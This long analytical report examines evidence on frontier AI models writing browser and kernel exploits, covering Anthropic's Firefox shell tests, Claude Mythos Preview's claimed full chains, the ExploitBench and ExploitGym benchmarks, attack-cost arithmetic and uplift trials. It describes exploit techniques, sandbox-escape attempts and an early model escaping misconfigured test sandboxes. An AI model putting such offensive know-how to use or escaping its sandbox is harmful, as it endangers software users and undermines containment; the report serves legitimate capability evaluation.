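In the March experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally turned a Firefox flaw into code execution in a JavaScript shell. This makes browsing the web more dangerous only if several other conditions hold. The attacker needs a flaw that is still present in the victim's browser. The exploit has to work in the full Firefox browser, and must then either escape the process sandbox or reach something worth stealing inside it. The victim has to open the page. Finally, the model adds to the danger only if the attacker could not have done all this just as cheaply without it.

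Anthropic's test covered none of these steps, so the result could overstate the threat. The result could also understate the threat, because the model lacked some advantages that a well-funded attacker could give it.

### Where the test was easier than a real attack

The biggest difference between the test and ordinary Firefox is the missing process sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged that Firefox's layered defences would have contained these exploits. It said the test environment also lacked other security features but didn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how much they mattered. Such protections can matter a great deal. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models 898 exploit-writing tasks with standard protections switched off, and most of the successes disappeared when they switched the protections on.

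The model also started with known flaws and with inputs that triggered them. *PACEbench* (2025), another set of hacking tests, criticises this kind of setup as an "assumption of guilt", because the agent is told from the start that its target is vulnerable. A real attacker may spend weeks on code that contains nothing useful. The search also costs money. Anthropic claims that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, which implies about $200 per flaw, or $4,400 for all 22, slightly more than the whole exploit test cost. The attacker then needs the flaw to stay unfixed, but Mozilla had fixed all 22 before Anthropic published its results.

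Stronger models may depend less on being given the flaw. In the ExploitGym tests, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 broke into 210 targets but used the supplied flaw in only 120 of them. Models that didn't use the supplied flaw had usually noticed a more useful one nearby, so the testers had still pointed them to weak code.

The hints in the March test probably gave less of an advantage, since an attacker can vary the starting point just as easily.

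Failed attempts in the test also had no consequences beyond a cost of about $11 each. A failed attack on a real person may crash the browser, which can alert the victim or leave evidence that leads the browser's maker to the flaw.

The exploits did not have to be reliable, either. Each had to work on a second system, but Ben Asher and colleagues did not report how often it would have worked on other systems. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) set a stricter standard for exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine. It ran each submission three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and gave credit only for what worked in all three runs. This ruled out 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses.

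Lee and Brumley warn against treating their scores as the success rate of real attacks. The victim may have a different browser version, or the browser's memory may be in a different state. A real attacker also has to replace the harmless test payload with a useful one, get past security software and keep access afterwards.

In the March test, no defenders were trying to catch the model, and the checker ran the exploit itself, so nobody had to lure a victim to a page. Many hacking tests differ from real attacks in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own language model, describes tests in which the model had to retrieve hidden text from isolated practice targets. It treats success in those tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence of real uplift, partly because real operations are less well defined and face active defenders.

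### Where a real attacker would have more

Crowdfense's 2024 price range for a Chrome exploit chain started at $2 million, which would pay for 175,000 attempts at the March test's price per attempt. Anyone who expects to sell an exploit for a fraction of that sum can afford far more than 350 attempts.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) describes an experiment in which extra spending kept producing results. Heelan gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and set six tasks with different protections and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. A full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $150, including the other runs under way at the time. Heelan concluded that the budget limited the results before the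 models' abilities did.

Opus 4.5 did well on QuickJS but produced no exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test. Heelan estimates that the engines in Firefox and Chrome have about ten times as much code as QuickJS and are at least ten times as complex. A model's apparent capability can therefore depend heavily on the target.

When Wang and colleagues extended their time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks. So longer attempts might have changed the March result very little, although more attempts from different starting points could have helped.

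Test limits can hide much of what stronger models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, caps how much text a model may process in its hacking tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's researchers said that without the cap, success rates would be too high for them to reliably estimate the length of the tasks the models could handle.

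The model in the March test also had little human help. Wang and colleagues think skilled attackers could finish an exploit that a model had only half built, so an expert might have done so in this test. It is uncertain how much an expert would gain from a model's help. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineered programs, meaning they worked out what the programs did without the source code. With a language model, the novices understood programs about twice as fast, but the experts hardly improved. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a research group's summary of the same experiment, lists vulnerability detection as the worst use of the models because false alarms damaged trust and performance.

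That experiment used older models and did not involve writing exploits, so it is weak evidence of what an expert could do with Opus 4.6. It does show that experts don't automatically benefit from using a model. People may also rely on a model more than they intend. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that many teams at a live hacking contest planned to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it entire tasks once they were under time pressure.

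Attackers could also build better software around the model. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in their own plain setup and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. With Codex, the average run cost $10 instead of $51, and the model completed an exploit it had narrowly missed in the plain setup.

Extra guidance can also make a model perform worse. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders, such as a prompt to submit unfinished work for checking, GPT-5.5 built exploit primitives for 22 of the 41 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to 8. An attacker would have to adapt such tools to each model, and it may be easier to use several models. In the ExploitGym tests, the best model solved 157 tasks within two hours. Wang and colleagues counted 239 tasks that at least one model had solved, but that total includes longer runs.

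The March result applies to the models of early 2026. An attacker who cannot exploit a flaw with one model can try again with the next, if nobody has fixed the flaw by then.

### The case for testing one stage

Despite these problems, the test without the sandbox was still useful in March 2026, because a test of only complete attacks would probably have given every Claude model a score of zero. Anthropic would then have seen no difference between Opus 4.6, which sometimes succeeded in the shell, and the five models that never did. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes a similar benefit of BountyBench, whose tasks come from different parts of an attack. This variety helps testers avoid scores that are all close to zero or all close to the maximum.

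Testing one stage can also provide an early warning. Once a model can take over a content process, developers know that one obstacle is weakening and can strengthen the others. Ben Asher and colleagues presented their result as such a warning. It is more urgent because some attackers can buy the missing sandbox escape.

A narrow test also makes it easier to understand why a model succeeded or failed. If an attempt at a full chain fails, the model might have chosen a useless flaw, mishandled memory or been blocked by the process sandbox. A failure in the shell has fewer possible causes. This is partly why the researchers could suggest that the model succeeded with CVE-2026-2796 because exploiting it needed little preparation of memory.

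Failure on an easy version of a task can also be informative. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* gives the example of HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the exact lines of code that contain a planted flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw with this help is unlikely to succeed when it also has to find the flaw.

However, this reasoning applies only to a model working alone. A model that cannot finish an exploit might still save an expert weeks by explaining unfamiliar code or trying out ideas, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* goes too far in treating success on its tests as necessary for real uplift.

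A single-stage test also can't show how long the other obstacles will last, and the stage that is easiest to test may not be the one that holds attackers back. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. If sandbox escapes are as scarce as the brokers' prices suggest, the March test left out a bottleneck.

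### How much a second layer could add

The March figures can illustrate how much the missing process sandbox might add to the cost of a successful exploit. An attempt cost about $11.43, and a success took an average of 175 attempts, or about $2,000. Suppose that escaping the process sandbox had the same cost per attempt and the same success rate. Nobody has measured this, and the real numbers could be very different.

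If the attacker can check each stage separately, the costs add. The attacker spends about $2,000 on an exploit for the content process, keeps it, and spends another $2,000 on the sandbox escape, for a total of about $4,000.

If the attacker can check only the whole chain, each attempt has to include both stages, so it costs about $22.86. Both stages must also work in the same attempt, which has a 1/175 × 1/175 chance, or one in 30,625. The expected cost is therefore about $700,000.

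| What the attacker can check | Expected attempts | Cost per attempt | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately | 175 for each stage | $11.43 | $4,000 |
| Only the whole chain | 30,625 | $22.86 | $700,000 |

The second attacker pays 175 times as much to get through the same two layers, because they often throw away a working stage without knowing that only the other stage failed. A third layer of equal difficulty would raise the cost to about $6,000 for the first attacker and $184 million for the second.

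On the same assumptions, 350 attempts at the full chain would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of producing even one success. If Anthropic had tested the full chain with that many attempts, it would almost certainly have missed the progress that the shell test revealed.

These sums are illustrations, not estimates of what an attacker would pay. Two successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if every attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, the data would be consistent with an average cost of anywhere from about $560 to $16,500 per exploit. The cost of the whole chain in the second case depends on the square of the success rate, so it could be anywhere from about $54,000 to $48 million.

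The attempts were not independent draws, because they involved different flaws. Both successes may have come from one unusually easy flaw. In that case, the model's chance with that flaw was much higher than one in 175. Its chance with most of the others may have been close to zero, so paying for more attempts at them might achieve nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has a second flaw that makes a sandbox escape possible, and the March search does not appear to have found one. An attacker without such a flaw has to search for one or buy one, and a search may fail no matter how much the attacker spends.

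### Which layers an attacker can rehearse

For browsers, the lower figure is closer to the attacker's real situation. Anyone can download Firefox or Chrome, run it with the process sandbox on, and watch what happens inside. An attacker with a working exploit for the content process can keep it and work on the escape separately. The process sandbox then requires another flaw and another exploit, but the attacker doesn't have to get everything right at once. Lee and Brumley gave models a similar freedom within V8. The models could submit work for checking as often as they liked, and they kept credit for each exploit primitive while working on the next.

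Heelan thinks models are suited to exploit development because an agent can search for an exploit in its own copy of the target, and a program can check quickly and accurately whether the exploit works. Success then depends largely on how much the attacker spends on the search.

Other parts of an attack allow less practice. Heelan's examples are using an exploit to get into a particular network, moving between its computers, keeping access and stealing data. The attacker has to do some of this work in the real environment, where one wrong action can reveal the intrusion and end it. Heelan's experiments provide less evidence about these tasks. As a public sign of progress, Heelan suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that run live computer systems on their own, since those agents could also make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting a company's main database.

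In an invented example, an attacker has a working exploit for the content process but can test sandbox escapes only on victims' machines. Each try has a 1 in 175 chance of working, as before, and a 1 per cent chance of leading to discovery and a fix. The attacker has a little over a one in three chance of succeeding before being discovered. If the chance of discovery rises to 10 per cent per try, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5 per cent. A larger budget makes little difference, because discovery ends the attempts before the money runs out.

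Security layers therefore protect most when an attacker can't test an exploit against them offline. The standard process sandbox in a public browser provides less of this protection because the attacker can study an identical copy. A company's custom security software setup and server monitoring are harder to test against. Fast updates also help, since an exploit that worked in testing may fail on the version the victim is running at the time of the attack.

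### What a good uplift study reports

No published trial appears to have compared people developing browser exploits with and without a language model. The closest is a trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI models. The challenges formed three attack chains, one of which involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The trial focused on attackers below expert level, and its summary doesn't mention browsers.

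The models made little measurable difference to whether people completed the chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Models refused at least one request from half of the people with access, which slowed them down.

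These findings, published in May 2026, were out of date within weeks. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported that newer Claude models had solved every challenge, each in under an hour and all for less than $20 in total. The researchers used an agent instead of a chatbot, gave it simple instructions without meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a program froze. People had almost never completed the harder challenges, so this result suggests large uplift on those tasks. But the targets had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues now want tests that include them.

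A study of browser exploits would need to report several things that the March experiment covered only in part.

| | What to report | March Firefox experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Protections | Results with each protection on and off | Process sandbox off throughout |
| Human help | Who helped, how much and at what point | "Minimal" help, with no details |
| Cost | Model use, labour, failed attempts and the search for flaws | About $4,000 for model use only |
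| Reliability | How often a finished exploit works on fresh machines | Exploit had to work on a second system; no success rate |
| Comparison group | Results of similar people without the model | None |

A study should specify which protections were on, because two tests "with a sandbox" may have little in common. In Heelan's hardest task, operating-system restrictions stopped the program from opening a command line, but GPT-5.2 still managed to write a file, which Firefox's process sandbox is meant to prevent. A study should also turn protections on one at a time, so that readers can tell which of them stopped the model.

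Researchers should publish enough detail for others to check the result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends making a test's design, scoring and difficulty clear and ideally open to inspection. For exploit tests, researchers could publish the checker's rules and the number of failed attempts without releasing the exploits.

The comparison group matters because people may do just as well without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2 per cent of those with language models completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the internet-only group, the 5.2 per cent figure might have looked like evidence that the models had enabled a few novices to do the work.

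Running such a comparison is harder with AI than with a medicine. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of these trials. One problem was that a company may update its model during a trial, so participants don't all use the same version. Another was that AI has become part of everyday work, so it is hard to keep the comparison group from using it, or even to decide what that group should have. The solutions they collected include using a fixed version of the model and agreeing on standard comparison groups.

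Recruiting enough people for a trial would also be hard, because so few can write browser exploits. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A crossover design, in which each person works both with and without the model, would need fewer. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses one to study how people fix vulnerabilities. Each participant repairs two flaws by hand and two with a model, and each flaw is repaired by hand by some participants and with the model by others. Exploit writers could do the same with old browser flaws, as long as nobody attempted the same flaw twice, since anyone who had exploited it once would already know how.

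## April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the first claims of complete chains

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude was not yet building full chains, the kind of browser exploit that would do real harm. On 7 April, it announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and claimed that this model had built full chains.

Anthropic supported the announcement with exact figures from a repeat of the Firefox test, which again ran in the JavaScript shell without the process sandbox. It also claimed that the model had broken into complete browsers with their defences on, but withheld almost everything outsiders would need to check this.

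### The Firefox test repeated

Mozilla had fixed the March flaws in Firefox 148, so Anthropic turned the experiment into a standard test on Firefox 147. Anthropic explains the procedure in the model's system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine and ran five trials for each, 250 in all. In each trial, it told the model which category to start from, but the model could move on to others. As before, the model had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere.

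A trial earned full marks for code execution and half marks for partial control, meaning a crash that the model could steer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, reports that Mythos Preview achieved code execution 181 times and partial control another 29 times. The system card shows the results for all three models as charts. The table uses percentages transcribed from those charts in *Firefox 147* (hugobowne), with partial control calculated by subtraction.

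| Model | Code execution | Partial control only | Code execution without the two easiest flaws | Partial control only, without the two easiest flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 14.4% | About 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 80.8% |

In March, luck could have explained why one model succeeded twice and another never did. It cannot explain 181 successes against two.

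However, almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crashes that came from those two, Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4 per cent, or 11 successes if there were again 250 trials. Overall, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

The 72.4 per cent success rate therefore applies when two unusually exploitable flaws are available, and 4.4 per cent is a better guide to success with other flaws. An attacker with many crashes to choose from would naturally pick the easiest to exploit, and Mythos Preview was good at this. It settled on the same two flaws in nearly every trial, even when Anthropic had told it to start elsewhere. Without them, it still gained partial control in about four out of five trials, but it rarely went on to achieve code execution.

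Sonnet 4.6 did better once the two easiest flaws were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised these flaws as promising but could not build exploit primitives from them. With the flaws gone, it explored the other crashes more thoroughly. A weaker model's score can therefore depend on whether the test includes flaws that look promising but that the model cannot exploit.

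Another of Anthropic's internal tests suggests that easily exploitable flaws are uncommon. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades but took full control of only ten programs. Opus 4.6 didn't take full control of any.

### Misreadings of the 72.4 per cent

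Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Firefox test left out the process sandbox and other layered defences, so it could not measure how often the model escapes the sandbox.

Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits* treats the figure as a rate of sandbox exploits. It quotes Alderson's essay *has mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe*, which correctly attributes the figure to Firefox's JavaScript shell. But Alderson counts the engine's limits on JavaScript as a sandbox, and uses the figure to argue that sandboxes in general may be failing. Mythos Preview did break the engine's limits, but the process sandbox is a separate barrier.

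Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, and most of the 181 successes relied on the same two. Anthropic didn't show that any of the exploits worked in the complete browser. However, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Mythos Preview had turned flaws it found in Firefox into "181 usable attacks".

### The claims about complete browsers

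Elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues claim that Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major browser. They say it combined four vulnerabilities in one exploit that escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's.

The exploit used a JIT heap spray. JIT compilers make it hard for an attacker to predict where anything is in memory. A heap spray fills memory with many copies of the attacker's data, so that even a rough guess is likely to hit one. In the JIT version, the attacker gets the browser's own compiler to produce that data.

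It is unclear how much of the work the model did alone. Carlini and colleagues say that, for several browsers, it found ways to read and write memory and combined them into a heap spray without human help. The researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case, this produced an attack that let a page on one site read data from another, such as the victim's bank. In another, they added a sandbox escape and an operating-system exploit, so that visiting a page would let the attacker write to the victim's kernel. That would go further than a full chain needs to. This may be the four-vulnerability exploit, but they don't say so.

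Later in the post, however, Carlini and colleagues list a heap spray leading to a browser sandbox escape among the exploits the model wrote autonomously. They may mean a different exploit, or regard their own part as too small to mention. Whether the model needed their help matters for uplift, because a model that needs experts to guide it out of the sandbox mainly helps people who can already attack browsers.

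Carlini and colleagues also state that all the exploits in the post worked on a "fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". This can't be true of the Firefox shell exploits, and it doesn't fit two Linux exploits they explain in detail, which need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant. The statement appears in a passage on zero-days, so they probably meant only those, including the browser chains.

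The published account of Claude Mythos Preview's browser exploits omits technical details because nobody had yet fixed the flaws. It also omits the number of failed attempts, the cost and how reliably the exploits worked, which it could have included without helping attackers much. Readers need these facts, among others, to judge how far the model lowers the cost of an attack.

The post contains some anecdotes about uplift. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find ways to run code remotely on a target, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Expert testers said some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. These anecdotes are more relevant to uplift than anything in the March experiment, but Carlini and colleagues don't report how often such requests failed or compare these users with similar people working without the model.

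### What the cryptographic commitments can prove

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to some of its files, including two browser exploit chains, so that others can check the withheld claims later. Each commitment is a SHA-3 hash, a short string computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal the flaw. It also isn't feasible to produce a different file with the same hash, so Anthropic cannot swap in a better exploit later.

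Anthropic promised to reveal the details once fixes were in place. Carlini and colleagues set a limit of 135 days after Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maker. Once Anthropic releases a file, anyone can compare its hash with the one from April. A match would prove that the file existed then, so Anthropic could not have written it later, perhaps with a newer model. Researchers could also run the exploit against the old version of the browser to see which protections it defeats.

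Until then, a hash proves almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could even be empty. Even after release, an exploit file wouldn't show whether a model or a person wrote it, how much help the model had, or how many attempts failed. Anthropic could also have published hashes of records of the model's work, but for the browser chains it listed only hashes of the exploits.

thinkingaides, in *Phase Shift*, a blog post, counted the hashes among the reasons to take Anthropic's report seriously. That is reasonable to a point, since Anthropic would look foolish if it later failed to produce the files. But this is an argument about the company's reputation, and the hashes themselves add no technical evidence that the exploits work.

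Anthropic could also reveal only the files that support its claims, but a public record of every commitment makes such selective disclosure easier to notice. Anthropic (2026) later began keeping such a record for flaws in open-source software on its disclosure dashboard, where withdrawn commitments stay visible and are labelled. The dashboard had 7,349 entries by 2 November.

In October, Anthropic described exploit chains against Chrome and Safari, built with an unreleased model. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) does not connect these chains to the April hashes, so they can't be treated as the promised proof.

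### Doubts and replies

Penligent, a security vendor, thought readers were right to separate what Anthropic had proved in public from what it only claimed. It also credited Anthropic with publishing its methods, its disclosure rules and some partial case studies, which it found consistent with one another. Anthropic explained one of these cases, the FreeBSD exploit, in full, so others can check it. This makes the browser claims more believable, but FreeBSD is an operating system and the exploit did not have to escape a browser's sandbox.

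Few outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported the model's scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Outsiders had largely designed both benchmarks, but Anthropic ran the tests itself. ExploitBench's creators then checked the results for their benchmark.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the announcement, notes that Anthropic had not reported how many of its "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities anyone had validated. Carlini and colleagues partly answer this in their post, reporting that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the 198. By November, according to Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of 6,376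 findings as valid. Anthropic had hired those firms, but the sample is large enough to make widespread false alarms unlikely. The sample supports Anthropic's claims about finding flaws but doesn't show how many of them an attacker could exploit.

When the two easiest flaws were removed from the test, the success rate fell by a factor of about 16. Mythos Preview still achieved code execution in 4.4 per cent of trials, and Opus 4.6 in practically none. The drop gives some support to a reader's comment on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), which dismissed Anthropic's claims as "marketing hype" once the two well-known exploits are removed. However, removing the easiest flaws also makes the test less like a real attack, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. The test used a version of Firefox that Mozilla had already replaced, so it does not show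 how often such easy flaws turn up in the current version, which is the important question for browser users.

### Where the defences held

Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found a number of memory flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. The researchers attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

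Mythos Preview did much better as a local user, someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four vulnerabilities to gain complete control. Local attackers have an advantage because they can run programs, arrange memory to suit an exploit and observe the results, while remote attackers usually get much less feedback. A web page has some of the same advantages as a local user because its scripts run on the victim's computer. The failure of the remote Linux attacks is therefore only weak evidence that browsers would resist attack.

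Two other failures are more relevant to isolation. The model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps simulated computers apart on a shared machine. The flaw let a program inside one simulated computer write to memory outside it, but the model could not turn this into a working exploit. According to Anthropic's summary in the system card, outside testers found that an early version of the model could escape sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes. It found no new way out of a sandbox that was properly configured and up to date. The summary doesn't describe that sandbox, which may have little in common with a browser's. Anthropic also cautions that the model was still improving as testers let it process more text, up to the limit they had set.

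The Linux result no longer held by October, when, according to Mynavi News, Anthropic reported that its unreleased model had remotely taken complete control of Linux servers that used a networking feature called Multipath TCP. The attack did not require an account.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues argue that models will weaken some defences much more than others. Many defences make an exploit tedious, but not impossible, to build. This "friction" can deter people, whose time is expensive, but models can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. Carlini and colleagues say "hard barriers" should keep their value, and give as examples KASLR (address randomisation for the kernel) and the rule that memory is never both writable and executable.

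Their own cases support the claim about friction. In the FreeBSD attack, the model had room for 200 bytes of instructions and data but needed more than 1,000, so it spread them over six messages, which took more work but did not require another vulnerability. The model found the vulnerability and wrote the exploit without human help after the first request, whereas Opus 4.6 needed guidance from another company's researchers to exploit the same vulnerability.

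In one of the Linux exploits, a protection called HARDENED_USERCOPY stopped the model from reading the parts of kernel memory that exploit writers usually want. The model identified the parts it could still read and found what it needed there. The complete exploit cost less than $2,000 and took under a day. The model started from flaws that developers had already fixed, so this cost does not include finding them.

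The examples of hard barriers are less convincing. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got past KASLR several times, usually by using one flaw to learn addresses and another to change memory. In one case it needed no memory error to find an address, because the kernel exposes it by design. The FreeBSD exploit used return-oriented programming to get around the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable, and JIT compilation weakens that rule further in browsers.

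How well a protection holds up depends on what an attacker needs to get past it. If the attacker needs to do more work on the same flaw, the protection weakens as labour gets cheaper. If the attacker needs another flaw, the protection depends on how many suitable flaws exist and how hard they are to find. Models are making flaws easier to find, so this second kind of protection can weaken too.

Cheap searches don't always find useful flaws, though. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, but the most serious one could only crash a machine, which wouldn't be enough for an attacker who needed to take control of it.

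The Firefox figures can illustrate how much a second layer of defence helps. Suppose an attacker has to break two equally difficult layers in the same attempt. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 0.8 per cent, the second layer makes success 125 times less likely. At Mythos Preview's 72.4 per cent, it makes success only 1.4 times less likely. Without the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview's rate is 4.4 per cent, and the second layer makes success 23 times less likely. A second layer could therefore be almost useless or a serious obstacle against the same model, depending on whether that layer contains an easy flaw.

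The process sandbox is mostly a hard barrier, because escaping it requires another vulnerability. Persistence alone won't defeat it, but a steady supply of easily found escapes would. Anthropic's April claims imply that its researchers had at least one sandbox escape. They do not show how long it took to find or whether the model could readily find another after a fix.

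## May 2026: benchmarks that switch protections on and off

Anthropic's Firefox test left out the process sandbox, and outsiders could not check the company's claims about complete browsers. In May 2026, two groups of researchers published benchmarks of how well models exploit flaws that developers have already fixed. In ExploitBench, models attack V8 with the V8 sandbox on. In ExploitGym, they attack V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs with standard protections off, then retry the successful attacks with the protections on.

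With the protections switched on, Claude Mythos Preview lost about 70 per cent of its successes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost over 80 per cent, and the other models lost almost all of theirs. Neither benchmark includes a browser's process sandbox, so neither shows whether a model can build a full exploit chain.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in their ability to build exploits.

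### ExploitBench: five tiers with the V8 sandbox on

Lee and Brumley chose 41 fixed flaws in V8. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 for the first exploit that works against a version of V8 it has deployed, so the test resembles work that specialists do for money.

The model receives a short description of the flaw, the code that fixes it, and copies of V8 that it can freely alter and run. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of money or time because prices and response speeds vary widely between AI companies. Each model attempted each flaw three times, and its result combines everything it achieved across those attempts.

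An automatic checker looks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, rearranging memory between tests. Tier 5, the lowest, only requires the model's script to run the faulty lines of V8, which are identified from the fix. Tier 4 requires the script to trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the faulty version of V8 but not the fixed one. Tier 3 requires exploit primitives inside the V8 sandbox, such as forging an object or reading and writing chosen memory there.

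Tier 2 requires getting outside that region, either by learning where programs are in memory or by reading or writing anywhere in the process. Tier 1 requires taking control of the processor, which means sending it to an address the model could not have known in advance and then running the model's own instructions.

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws the four strongest models took to each level, without any reminders during the run.

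| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Tier 4: triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Tier 3: primitives inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Tier 2: access outside the V8 sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: control of the processor | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

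Of the five weaker models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 built any primitives, and neither escaped the V8 sandbox. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped the models that stopped there, because their failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws without reminders and 16 with them, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across the two groups. Lee and Brumley report that GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw, when running in Codex. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, puts the total at two.

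Bugcrowd also claims that GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox for around half of the flaws, but the preprint reports bypasses for two at most. Bugcrowd may mean primitives inside the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 built for 20 of the 41 flaws when it used Codex.

The type of flaw mattered a lot for the weaker models. They did best with type confusion in WebAssembly, the same kind of error that Opus 4.6 exploited in Firefox in March. GPT-5.5's success in the preprint also involved this kind of flaw. Errors in V8's JIT compilers were much harder to exploit, because the model has to work out how several stages of compilation affect one another. Mythos Preview's 18 successes involved six WebAssembly flaws, three connected with JIT compilation and related features, and nine from an older group.

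In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview succeeded with many different flaws, and it could not get full credit by switching to an easier one. This answers one doubt about the Firefox rerun in April, where almost all of its successes used the same two flaws.

These results may understate the strength of the V8 sandbox. Some Tier 2 capabilities involve only reading memory outside the sandbox's region, which V8's developers do not count as a breach, so code execution is the better measure of how often the sandbox failed. Each test also uses a version of V8 that had the flaw. Several flaws date from around the time V8's developers still described the sandbox as a sort of beta release, and the current version may be harder to escape.

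An attacker who reaches Tier 1 is still inside the process that runs V8. In Chrome, the attacker would control a single tab and need another exploit to get out. The headline of The Decoder's article *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* is therefore misleading. The article also describes the reminders as human hints, although a program sent them automatically.

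### What the exploits cost

A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, or $299 with reminders. A run with GPT-5.5 cost $51 in the plain setup, and one with Opus 4.7 cost $30. These averages include failed runs. At three runs for each of 41 flaws, Mythos Preview's 123 runs without reminders would have cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited.

By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's runs in Codex, at about $10 each, would have cost about $1,200 in total and exploited one flaw. The cost per exploited flaw was therefore similar for the two models, but one success is too few to reliably estimate the cost of the next. GPT-5.5's low cost per run is of little use to an attacker if the available flaw is one of the 40 it could not exploit.

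The cost also depends on the flaw. Mythos Preview exploited CVE-2024-2887, a type confusion in WebAssembly, in all three runs at a median cost of $43. GPT-5.5 exploited it in one run with Codex, for $17.80. An attacker who can choose among several known flaws would pay less than the average.

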